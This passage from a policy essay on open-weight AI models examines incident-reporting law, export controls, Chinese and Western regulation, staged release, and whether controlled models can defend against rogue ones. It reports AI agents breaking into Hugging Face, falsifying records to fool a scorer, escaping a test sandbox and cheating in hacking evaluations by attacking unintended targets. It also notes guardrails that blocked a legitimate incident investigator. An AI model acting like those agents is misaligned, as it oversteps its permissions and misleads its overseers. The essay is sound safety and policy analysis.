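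The disclosure did not stop other developers from publishing weights. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Moonshot had planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July. Moonshot then published the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. It offered both models through its own service for more than a week before the weights were due. UK AISI / CAISI used that interval, eleven days for Kimi K3, to test the model, but their preliminary assessment focused on hacking. Eleven days is enough for such tests, but hardly enough for a government to respond to a bad result.

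### Duties to report incidents

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems), ten days for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved.

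The Act only partly covers internal models. Its duties apply to models that a provider places on the EU market, and it excludes models used only for research and development before that point. Under the Commission's guidance, the duties apply throughout a marketed model's life, including its development. A model being developed for release is therefore probably covered, but one that a lab never intends to release may not be. Both kinds were involved in the July attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, so OpenAI probably could not have relied on this gap.

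California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. Large frontier developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, whether or not the model has been released. But loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July break-in injured nobody, and the agents involved seem to have falsified records mainly to fool an automated scorer, so it is doubtful that OpenAI had to report it.

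Neither set of rules would have shortened the 74 days, since both count their deadlines from when the developer knows about the incident. OpenAI's public statement came sooner than either required. The reports also go to officials, who don't have to pass them on to other developers. California exempts the reports from its public-records law and plans to publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

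The rules cover open-weight developers less reliably than the leading labs. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, less than either threshold, to train Kimi K2.5, one of the best open-weight models of early 2026. Newer and larger models may exceed the thresholds. Even then, it is the developer that must report incidents, and it may never hear of one involving a copy that somebody else runs. California also lets members of the public report incidents, but someone still has to notice what the model has done.

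## Whether the release of dangerous open models could be stopped

Warning is useful only if somebody can influence the developers who publish weights, and the most important of these developers are now in China. Seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026, according to a Mozilla report cited in Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. American and European governments have only indirect power over the companies that make these models. The Chinese government can control them directly and began to use some of that power in October, though apparently for reasons largely unrelated to loss of control.

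### How one developer can undo the restraint of the others

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Suppose ten developers could each train a dangerous model, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding it back. The chance that all ten hold back is only about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰), so a release is likely even if none of them is reckless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. If any member of a group can act alone, the member who most underestimates the danger decides for everyone.

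The argument is too strong if it implies that restraint is pointless. Only developers who can build dangerous models count, and there may be few of them. With three such developers instead of ten, the chance that all hold back rises to 73 per cent. Their decisions also aren't independent, since one government may be able to restrain several of them at once.

The next developer may also be well behind. By Raschka's figures for early December 2026, the best open-weight model, which was Chinese, trailed the closed frontier by 93 days, and the best American open-weight model trailed it by 177. If every Chinese developer had stopped releasing open models and Amazon had continued, the best open model might have been about 84 days further behind. Such a delay would be worthwhile, but it would not prevent dangerous releases.

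Each further release at the same level of capability also adds less danger than the first. This is clearest for misuse, because a criminal who already has a capable model gains little from a second one. It is less true of loss of control, because each new model goes through its own training and may develop different harmful tendencies. Every release is therefore another chance for a misaligned model to reach the public, even if it is no more capable than earlier ones.

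### What developers did after the July incident

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published an open letter defending open weights. The letter came three days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, but it was a response to the debut of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Axios also reported that the Trump administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon but not Anthropic.

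*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter on Microsoft's website, accepts that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but it argues against prohibition. Its reasons are that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. The letter discusses attackers at some length but never mentions an agent that its operator cannot stop.

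Many of them have money at stake. Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on, plans to spend $26 billion over five years developing such models, according to 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations that depend on customers paying for closed models. Lawfare quotes an Axios source close to the Trump administration as saying that leading labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Because there are commercial motives on both sides, a company's position is weak evidence of how large the danger is.

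In late July Anthropic published a separate statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but thought open weights could carry a higher risk of misuse and of "serious alignment problems" than closed models. Some officials were reportedly considering stopping American businesses from using Chinese models. Amodei argued that this would not help, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the users to worry about.

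Amodei instead proposed keeping powerful chips out of China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover alignment as well as hacking and biology. They would have to be global, so the Chinese government would need to agree, which he thought might be possible.

The statement does not specify what should happen to an open model that fails mandatory testing. Scott Alexander called it ambiguous on Astral Codex Ten, but added that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year and that readers could draw the obvious conclusion. If models had to pass before release, the testing could effectively ban the strongest open models, even though nobody had proposed a ban.

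Chinese developers kept publishing model weights, and Moonshot released Kimi K3's on 27 July as planned. In August the model got round a sandbox in which AISI was testing it, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Anyone could already download the weights when the news came out. The better-known escapes of 2026 involved closed models from leading labs, so this case is important evidence that open-weight models can behave the same way.

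Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3, a model that it had trained specifically to find software vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of this skill. In its staged release, Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. (Concordia AI also worked with Z.ai on their risk framework, so Wagner is not a disinterested observer.)

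OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August with a warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills are near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI had joined the letter about three weeks earlier. Z.ai published the weights anyway. It said it had given the model several layers of protection, including systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but an operator who downloads the weights can run the model without either system.

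Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3 followed on 29 September. Fasano and colleagues found that the simple techniques that usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards did not work on Claude models with their safeguards in place. The two companies' models were close in ability, with GLM-5.3 building working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Blanco also reports a reply by Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects. Lambert pointed out that more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model, which he thought weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of publicly known attacks is only mildly reassuring, because attackers seldom reveal their tools and victims may be unable to tell which model wrote an exploit.

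Meta's example shows that a developer can retreat from open release without a law requiring it. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (July 2024), Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and that hostile states would steal closed ones anyway. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a year later Meta had delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models behind paywalls, citing "novel safety concerns". Zuckerberg still backed the 2026 letter and praised open source for preventing the concentration of power. Chinese developers had meanwhile taken the lead in open models, so Meta's caution did little to keep strong ones from appearing.

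### Western laws and whom they reach

| Measure | Whom it reaches | Whether it can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based | Yes in law, but with little leverage over a developer that has no European business |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | No, it requires transparency |
| US export controls | Exporters of chips and of some closed models | No, once a developer has published the weights |
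| China's registration system and draft export controls | Chinese developers | Yes, if officials refuse permission |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | The governments and companies that signed | No, it sets no common limits |

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Developers of models that pose such risk must assess and reduce it whether or not the weights are public, and signatories to the accompanying code of practice must examine four risks, including loss of control. Özcan and colleagues explain that the code focuses on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to downstream users because a developer can hardly monitor an open model after release. Mistral, the leading French developer of open models, reportedly committed to the code.

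The European Commission can fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model. Either would be a serious threat to a company with customers in Europe, but much less of one to a company that gives its weights away from China and earns nothing in Europe. A withdrawal order also would not delete the copies that people had already made.

California and New York have each come close to regulating releases and then backed away. California's SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have made them responsible for some versions modified by others, which is why supporters of open models fought it so hard. Developers would have had to be able to shut down only the copies of a model under their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, which California passed a year later, contains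 no ban on risky releases. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with such a ban in 2025, but the governor negotiated changes that brought the act close to SB 53.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. The rule excluded published weights, so a developer could avoid the requirement by publishing its model's weights. It also tightened controls on cloud computing and protections against the theft of weights, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, write that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights, and that China exploits this by supporting open models.

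The first American export control on specific AI models applied to Anthropic, which does not publish its models' weights. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. The next day, according to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised its borderless access.

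Restricting the strongest models can hold back even people who ignore the rules, because the model they switch to may be weaker. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2, for example, was several months behind the frontier in hacking. The Next Web concluded that restricting a capable model removes the capability only from people who follow the rules, which would be right if equally good models were available elsewhere. Anthropic said they were and named GPT-5.5, but that model is also closed.

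In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed much stronger legislation for frontier labs, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A power to block training is more useful against open models than a power to recall them, because it takes effect before there are any weights to publish. But an American law would not bind Moonshot or Z.ai. The best open model was about 90 days behind in early December, so if only American labs waited that long, they could lose a good part of their lead. They would probably keep some of it, because open developers who distill the labs' models would have less to learn from.

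International commitments are weaker still. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States and China, the governments with the most power over developers of open models, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

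### China's position

Chinese officials have treated loss of control as a serious risk in policy documents for some time. According to The Straits Times, a safety framework issued under China's internet regulator in September 2024 said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026 the regulator and other bodies issued guidelines for AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a risk and call on developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. Two months later President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

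Not all of this concern is about rogue AI. According to Tech Policy Press, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, notes that "control" has broader meanings in Chinese politics, although an AI disaster would surely count as a loss of control. Chinese companies published weights despite the concern, and Tech Policy Press says the government could certainly have stopped them if it had wanted to.

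China's reasons for allowing open releases are mostly economic and strategic. Leading Chinese AI founders put the country about two years behind the United States in computing power, and Cheung and Wang argue that open weights help make up for this. Open weights also give Chinese chipmakers a model to design for. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares the strategy with Huawei's in telecoms. On this account, the aim is to give away the weights, sell products around them and profit from the resulting dependence.

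The same interests could lead Beijing to close some models. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about curbing overseas access. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. By August, Cheung and Wang saw a tiered system emerging, in which companies could publish basic models freely, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

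On 16 October, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models and agents. The controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not access through a developer's online service, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The government described the change as routine and aimed at no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS interpreted the proposal as a sign that China may be moving away from its long support for open models.

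Since the same day, developers of some technologies have also had to register transfers in advance, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Within a week, an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. So the new system has not kept the strongest Chinese models from the public, but officials could now use it to do so.

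The line Beijing has drawn happens to suit the problem of loss of control fairly well, because a developer can still monitor and shut down a model that foreigners can use only through a Chinese company's service. But Beijing seems to have drawn it to protect valuable technology. Officials reviewing releases for that purpose might approve a badly aligned model that contains no secrets, and a model confined to China could still escape its operators' control there. Amodei's idea of testing that includes China would add the missing criterion of whether a model is safe to release from its developer's control.

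### Leaks, copies and surveillance

Even if every government restricted releases, model weights could still be leaked or stolen. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. Stronger security would make theft harder, but after a single successful theft the developer would have no more control over the copies than if it had published the weights.

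Finding those copies would be close to impossible. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3's 320 billion parameters take up 320 gigabytes and Kimi K3.1 Pro's 3 trillion take up 3 terabytes, so either model fits on an ordinary external hard drive. According to AI Frontiers, bills in Congress would have made it a crime to upload certain open models, and in some cases to download them. Such a law would deter companies and most hobbyists. It would deter least the people who already intend to commit a crime, and they are among the most likely to let a dangerous agent loose.

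Full enforcement might need surveillance on a scale that few people would accept. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagined a technology that lets any small group cause mass destruction. He suggested that preventing this might take a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software and human officers monitor the recordings. He calculated that this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output if monitoring each person cost about $140 a year. Bostrom was exploring what an extreme danger might justify, and he recognised that such a system could itself enable tyranny.

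Enforcing a ban on dangerous open models would require surveillance of private homes only if one hidden copy on one private computer could cause a catastrophe. At present the strongest models are easy to hide, but running them takes a lot of hardware. Holding 3 terabytes of weights in memory takes about 38 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, or half as many if the operator compresses the model to half a byte per parameter. Equipment like that is normally in a data centre, where somebody sells the computing time and pays for the electricity, so governments could monitor it without monitoring everyone's home. But models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card have been matching earlier frontier models within about a year, so data centre inspections would catch models at a given level of danger for only a limited time.

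### Hosting sites, cloud companies and chips

Partial measures make a dangerous model harder to find, run or build. The weakest is a licence that forbids certain uses. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the Chinese military allegedly used Meta's models anyway.

Hosting sites have more influence. If Hugging Face required evidence of safety testing before it hosted a very capable model, developers who want wide adoption would have a strong reason to provide it. Determined users could still get the files elsewhere, including from Chinese hosting sites. But careless operators, one of the main worries for loss of control, mostly use whatever is popular and easy to install, so even a restriction that some people evade could change which models they use.

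For the largest models, cloud companies may be the best place to impose controls, because most operators have to rent the hardware. These companies could verify customers' identities, require basic monitoring for agents with broad permissions, and cut off agents that their operators had abandoned. Cutting off agents is especially valuable against loss of control because it works after the weights are public and without the operator's cooperation. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face all signed the July letter, which opposes prohibiting open weights but doesn't rule out such precautions. A provider that adopted them alone might lose customers to competitors, so the main countries that host data centres would probably need to require them by law.

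Chip controls act at an earlier stage, when future models are trained. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei argues that China makes too few chips to overtake the United States without American ones. He also argues that limiting China's chip supply would indirectly hamper open models outside American jurisdiction. American Action Forum describes how the controls have gradually expanded from chips to chipmaking equipment and to cloud services that let foreign companies use advanced chips remotely.

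Export controls have a mixed record so far. Chinese founders describe a two-year deficit in computing power, yet the best Chinese open model trailed the closed frontier by only about three months in December. Distillation, smuggling and more efficient methods may have helped narrow the gap. It might well have been smaller without the controls, but evidently a large disadvantage in chips does not produce an equally long lag in models. Just Security concludes that export controls can gain time but are unlikely to succeed against innovation that spreads through open releases and developer networks around the world. Khawam is more hopeful, arguing that the controls can still reduce the risk if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips are a better chokepoint than weights because customs officers can stop a shipment of hardware.

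### The case against restriction

Opponents of restriction have a stronger argument than the difficulty of enforcement. The essay in AI Frontiers argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. It adds that regulators should ask how confident anyone can be in an estimate of the risk, citing the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which found that experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI.

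The essay also objects to relying mainly on safeguards on models, since cybersecurity companies can fix vulnerabilities, banks can block transactions, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. Rules that hold a developer liable for whatever others do with its model favour closed developers, who keep control of their models. Exempting cheaper models doesn't solve this, because an open developer whose model crosses the cost threshold suddenly faces duties that it has no clear way to meet.

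People would lose a lot if open models always had to stay behind the frontier, because companies and public agencies would depend on a few firms for a technology they could not inspect or adapt. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing such a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's October 2026 article. AISI, which takes the risks of open weights seriously, lists private hosting and some kinds of safety research among their benefits. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that he saw no real alternative, since restricting American developers would not keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* makes the related complaint that fear of open models cedes ground to China.

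Parts of this case now look weak. In August 2025 the essay could state that the best models offered bad actors only negligible advantages. A year later an open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits, and AI agents had broken into real companies. The essay's examples of outside defences also fit misuse better than loss of control. A bank can block a fraudulent payment whoever makes it, but nobody on the essay's list is responsible for stopping an agent whose operator has lost control of it. The letter's signatories compare open weights with open-source software, where outsiders find flaws and maintainers fix them. Outsiders can find flaws in a published model too, but most operators have no easy way to fix them.

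The two sides are closer on practical steps than their rhetoric suggests. The essay allows for requiring frontier developers, if necessary, to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the results with government bodies and document why they decided to publish. Amodei wants mandatory testing of the most capable models. Both positions leave room for staged release, in which a model starts closed and becomes more accessible as evidence of its safety accumulates. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system along these lines. The two sides mainly disagree about what should happen when the evidence is unclear. Under the essay's rule, the developer may publish, while under Özcan and colleagues' approach it must wait until it can credibly show that it can reduce the risks.

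For loss of control, the second rule seems better for frontier models, because the evidence will usually be unclear and a release cannot be undone. The rule is harder to justify for models well behind the frontier, because people have had time to learn how they behave and their weights add little to what is already public.

### What a delay is worth

Most of these measures would delay dangerous releases but not prevent them. Each day of delay gives others another day to prepare. Z.ai's two-week delay gave security partners an early look at GLM-5.3, but two weeks would have made almost no difference in the pessimistic case calculated earlier, where the response came 11.5 months after the open model.

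Delaying every release would do more than delaying one. If every developer withheld its weights for six months after first offering a model as a service, each model would still become public, but the best open model would always be up to six months further behind. Developers could also monitor use during those six months and withdraw a model if they found it evading its restrictions. This monitoring period is the strongest reason to prefer staged release to a short round of tests, since some of the July agents' worst behaviors became apparent only after weeks of work.

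The value of a delay depends on how people use it. Defenders used their early access to Mythos Preview to repair software, and cloud companies could use a similar period to prepare for unsupervised agents. Lambert warned in *Interconnects* in April 2026 that a broad policy against open weights could weaken cybersecurity, and a delay could do the same if defenders lost access to good models in the meantime. Giving vetted defenders access first, as both Anthropic and Z.ai did, avoids much of this harm.

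Alexander expects governments to impose a ban only after the first serious attack with an open model. He argues on Astral Codex Ten that the public hates to prepare for threats but reacts fiercely once they materialise. He therefore thinks campaigners should save their political capital for superintelligent AI, which might act without warning. He is relaxed about a takeover by open models in particular, because he expects aligned closed models to be about six months ahead.

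His prediction about politics may be right, although the July break-in led to no such reaction against open models, perhaps because the agents responsible were closed ones. Relying on it is less comforting, because a ban passed after the first disaster would apply to the next model, while the one that caused the disaster would already be on thousands of hard drives. If that model had escaped human control and was copying itself, the ban would have no effect on it.

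## Whether better-controlled models could defend against uncontrolled ones

Once a dangerous model is on thousands of hard drives, the remaining defences are to make computers harder to break into, remove rogue copies and limit the harm they do. Many people who see loss of control as mainly a problem for labs expect the labs' own models to do much of this work. How far they are right depends on who can use those models and what kind of attack the models have to stop.

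### Three versions of the argument

The researcher who replied beneath Dickson's first post made the most cautious version of the argument, claiming only that controlling the best models is worthwhile even if other people are careless with theirs. Controlled models could, for instance, find software flaws before an attacker does, or compete so well for money and computing power that a rogue system never becomes a major force, though the argument doesn't imply that these defences would succeed.

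The point about competition is easier to accept. On the figures given earlier, a rogue model running on two million hijacked household devices would have about as much computing power as a few dozen data-centre chips. Labs spend computing power on monitoring that a rogue agent does not, but this is small compared with their advantage. OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors. However, an agent can do a lot of harm without rivalling a lab.

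Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that if closed models are aligned and open ones are dangerous, the closed models will have about six months to warn people, prepare and work out a strategy. Even after that, he expects defenders to have the advantage over attackers. He does not explain why, but presumably he thinks the defenders would have the stronger models and most of the computing power. His argument depends on companies learning to align their models, which he thinks nobody can do yet.

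Daniel Kokotajlo's version, which Dickson quotes at length in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, is much stronger. If some minor lab published the weights of a model in 2028 that was as good as the best one of February 2027, an "army of superintelligences" would, in Kokotajlo's scenario, already be at work in the economy and the military. If terrorists used the open model to build a biological weapon, these systems would probably discover them, especially with access to the data and infrastructure of American intelligence agencies. Kokotajlo thought that even mirror life would no longer be so threatening. These are organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. The superintelligences would know how to stop mirror life or, if they couldn't, how to keep people safe while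 it wrecked the biosphere, though it is very generous to call the second outcome a successful defence.

### Surveillance and the size of the lead

Dickson replies that Kokotajlo's version assumes worldwide surveillance of open-model users, backed by military force, and assumes that somebody could set this up by about 2028. *AI 2027* does not mention such a system, and some of its later events seem inconsistent with one. Few AI leaders would publicly support it. In his early 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei warned that some large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should perhaps count as a crime against humanity.

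Dickson also doubts that one country could impose such a system on the rest, even if superintelligence gave it the technical means. Other governments would have to agree, and proposals for US-China cooperation had got no further than reviving talks about AI. Timing was another problem. In Dickson's view, an early form of the bioweapons danger was already present in February 2026, but the superintelligences that were supposed to contain it did not exist.

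These objections are strong against a defence that has to find attackers before they act, but much weaker where defenders can protect the target instead. Someone who fixes a flaw in a web server does not need to know who is running which model, or where. So the objection about surveillance is much stronger for pathogens than for hacking.

It is harder to tell whether the lead is large enough. Most estimates from 2026 put open models two to eight months behind, but frontier progress seems to have sped up during the autumn, which makes each month of lead a larger advantage. Kokotajlo's version requires a lead so large that the open model hardly matters. The researcher's version can work with a smaller lead, but it still depends on four conditions.

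| Condition | Cyberattacks | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| The leading models are under control | Not reliably, since OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face | Same difficulty, because the same models would do the work |
| Defenders can use them | Partly, through schemes for trusted users | Partly, since safeguards also block some legitimate biology |
| Fixes spread faster than attacks | Sometimes, but many owners never install them | Seldom, because people have to make and distribute them |
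| More computing power can stop the attack | To a large extent | Only in part, because much of the work is physical |

### Whether the defenders' own models are under control

In July 2026, Hugging Face had to defend itself against models from OpenAI, a leading lab. The break-in shows that defenders will not necessarily have the strongest models. It does not show that labs are incapable of controlling their models, because OpenAI had removed safeguards that would probably have helped.

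Models from other developers behaved similarly. In the same month, AISI reported that each of the five frontier models it had tested tried to cheat in between 8 and 14 per cent of its hacking evaluation runs, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. AISI considers those rates a lower bound. One of the most common ways of cheating was to attack a system other than the intended target, which GPT-5.6 Sol did in about half of the runs in which it cheated.

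Imperfect control would be a serious fault in a model that guards a network, because it needs wide access and may have to act before a person can review its decisions. It matters less for slower work. If a model reports a flaw in a program, an engineer can reproduce the flaw, and other people can review the repair before anyone installs it. Labs could therefore use imperfectly controlled models to strengthen software well before they could safely let them defend networks unsupervised.

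### Hugging Face and the models that refused

Hugging Face first detected the break-in through a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. Its staff then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and find out what the intruders had done. The company says this analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the staff first tried frontier models through the developers' commercial services, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff then switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on the company's own machines, so the stolen credentials in the log never left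 its systems. OpenAI's statement, quoted in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026), confirms that Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its infrastructure and begun the reconstruction with open models before the two companies' teams made contact.

OpenAI's models carried out the attack, Anthropic's were no use for investigating it, and a Chinese model several months behind the frontier was used instead. This is partly encouraging for defence in general. Defenders have their own logs, know their own systems and can cut off access, so they may not need a better model than the attacker has. But it is a problem for the idea that the leading models will protect everyone else, because defenders can't always use them.

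Hugging Face advises having a capable model vetted and ready on one's own hardware before an attack, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The company earns its money from hosting open models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the problem it describes is real. A reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether organisations with fewer chips could do the same, and another replied that four small desktop AI computers would run GLM-5.2 well enough.

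Labs can also solve the problem by giving known defenders fewer restrictions. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for cyber defence, and Anthropic similarly gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview. These arrangements work best for large organisations that apply in advance. A small hosting company attacked at the weekend may not have been approved for any of them.

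Hugging Face got the agents off its own servers, but they turned to OpenAI's network instead and stopped only when OpenAI, their operator, ended the runs. If an open-weight agent had no operator, or its operator did not want to stop it, victims could remove it from their own machines, but it could then move on to others.

### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, many more defenders faced a test at the same time. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reported that an OpenAI model had found a serious weakness in PHP, a programming language that about 70 per cent of websites use. The weakness was actually two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

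According to GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), PHP's maintainers reserved official identifiers for the flaws on 12 October and planned to publish fixes on 21 October. Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026), a running collection of reports, notes that someone tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, before the fixes were due. The attempt was recorded by a decoy server that Amazon runs to attract attackers, but Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned about the flaws. Several versions of exploit code were circulating by the early hours of 21 October, about twelve hours before the fixes came out.

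Defenders could act before the fixes came out, however. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that the security company had a filter running 3 hours and 47 minutes before the fixes, and that it blocked requests from 17 addresses before the official description of the flaws appeared. Many websites and Japanese banks went offline until the update could be installed.

Many attacks followed, and most failed. By 28 October GreyNoise had counted about 209,000 attempts and confirmed two successes, both against decoys it had deliberately left vulnerable. On 26 October SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no widespread exploitation. One security firm blamed the flaws for an attack on a European government agency, then withdrew the claim.

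This outcome reflects both a fast defence and flaws that were harder to exploit than people had feared. Germany's cybersecurity agency recognised the difficulty within a day of the fixes, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). One explanation in Tsai's collection is that an attack has to hit the same "slot" on the server repeatedly, and on a busy website other visitors' requests keep changing the order. Few attempts succeeded even against decoys that nobody had patched, which patching cannot explain. The difficulty may not last, because Trail of Bits, a security company, says it has an unpublished exploit that works on ordinary server configurations under load.

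*Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign in which a skilled attacker succeeded with an exploit they had written for one particular type of firewall. The security firm Dream attributes the campaign to a Chinese group. The attacker started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed it to 240 targets and broke into 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October. Two of the 24 seemed to belong to an environment affiliated with the US government. To gain full control, the attacker combined the exploit with a second flaw, in Linux. Dream found signs that the attacker had used DeepSeek and Kimi and had installed Anthropic's Claude Code. If Dream is right, the fixes had been public for only two or three days when these targets were breached.

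Other machines may stay vulnerable for years. PHP 8.1 and older versions get no official fix, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that many servers run outdated versions. A spreading agent could use these machines as footholds, although few would have chips powerful enough to run a capable model. A published fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was, as GLM-5.3's exploits for Firefox showed.

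In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced a real emergency or had overreacted. The case is good evidence that a leading model can find an important flaw in time for defenders to act first, but much weaker evidence that defenders can act fast enough everywhere. An agent that copies itself would be a harder test, because defenders would have to remove existing copies as well as block the way in.

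### Why pathogens are a harder case

Computing power is directly useful against hacking. A lab can run thousands of copies of a model to search a program for flaws, and once someone has written a fix, sending it to another million computers costs very little. A defender with a better model and more chips can hope to find most of the flaws that a weaker attacker would find. Owners still have to install the fixes, though automatic updates can do some of this.

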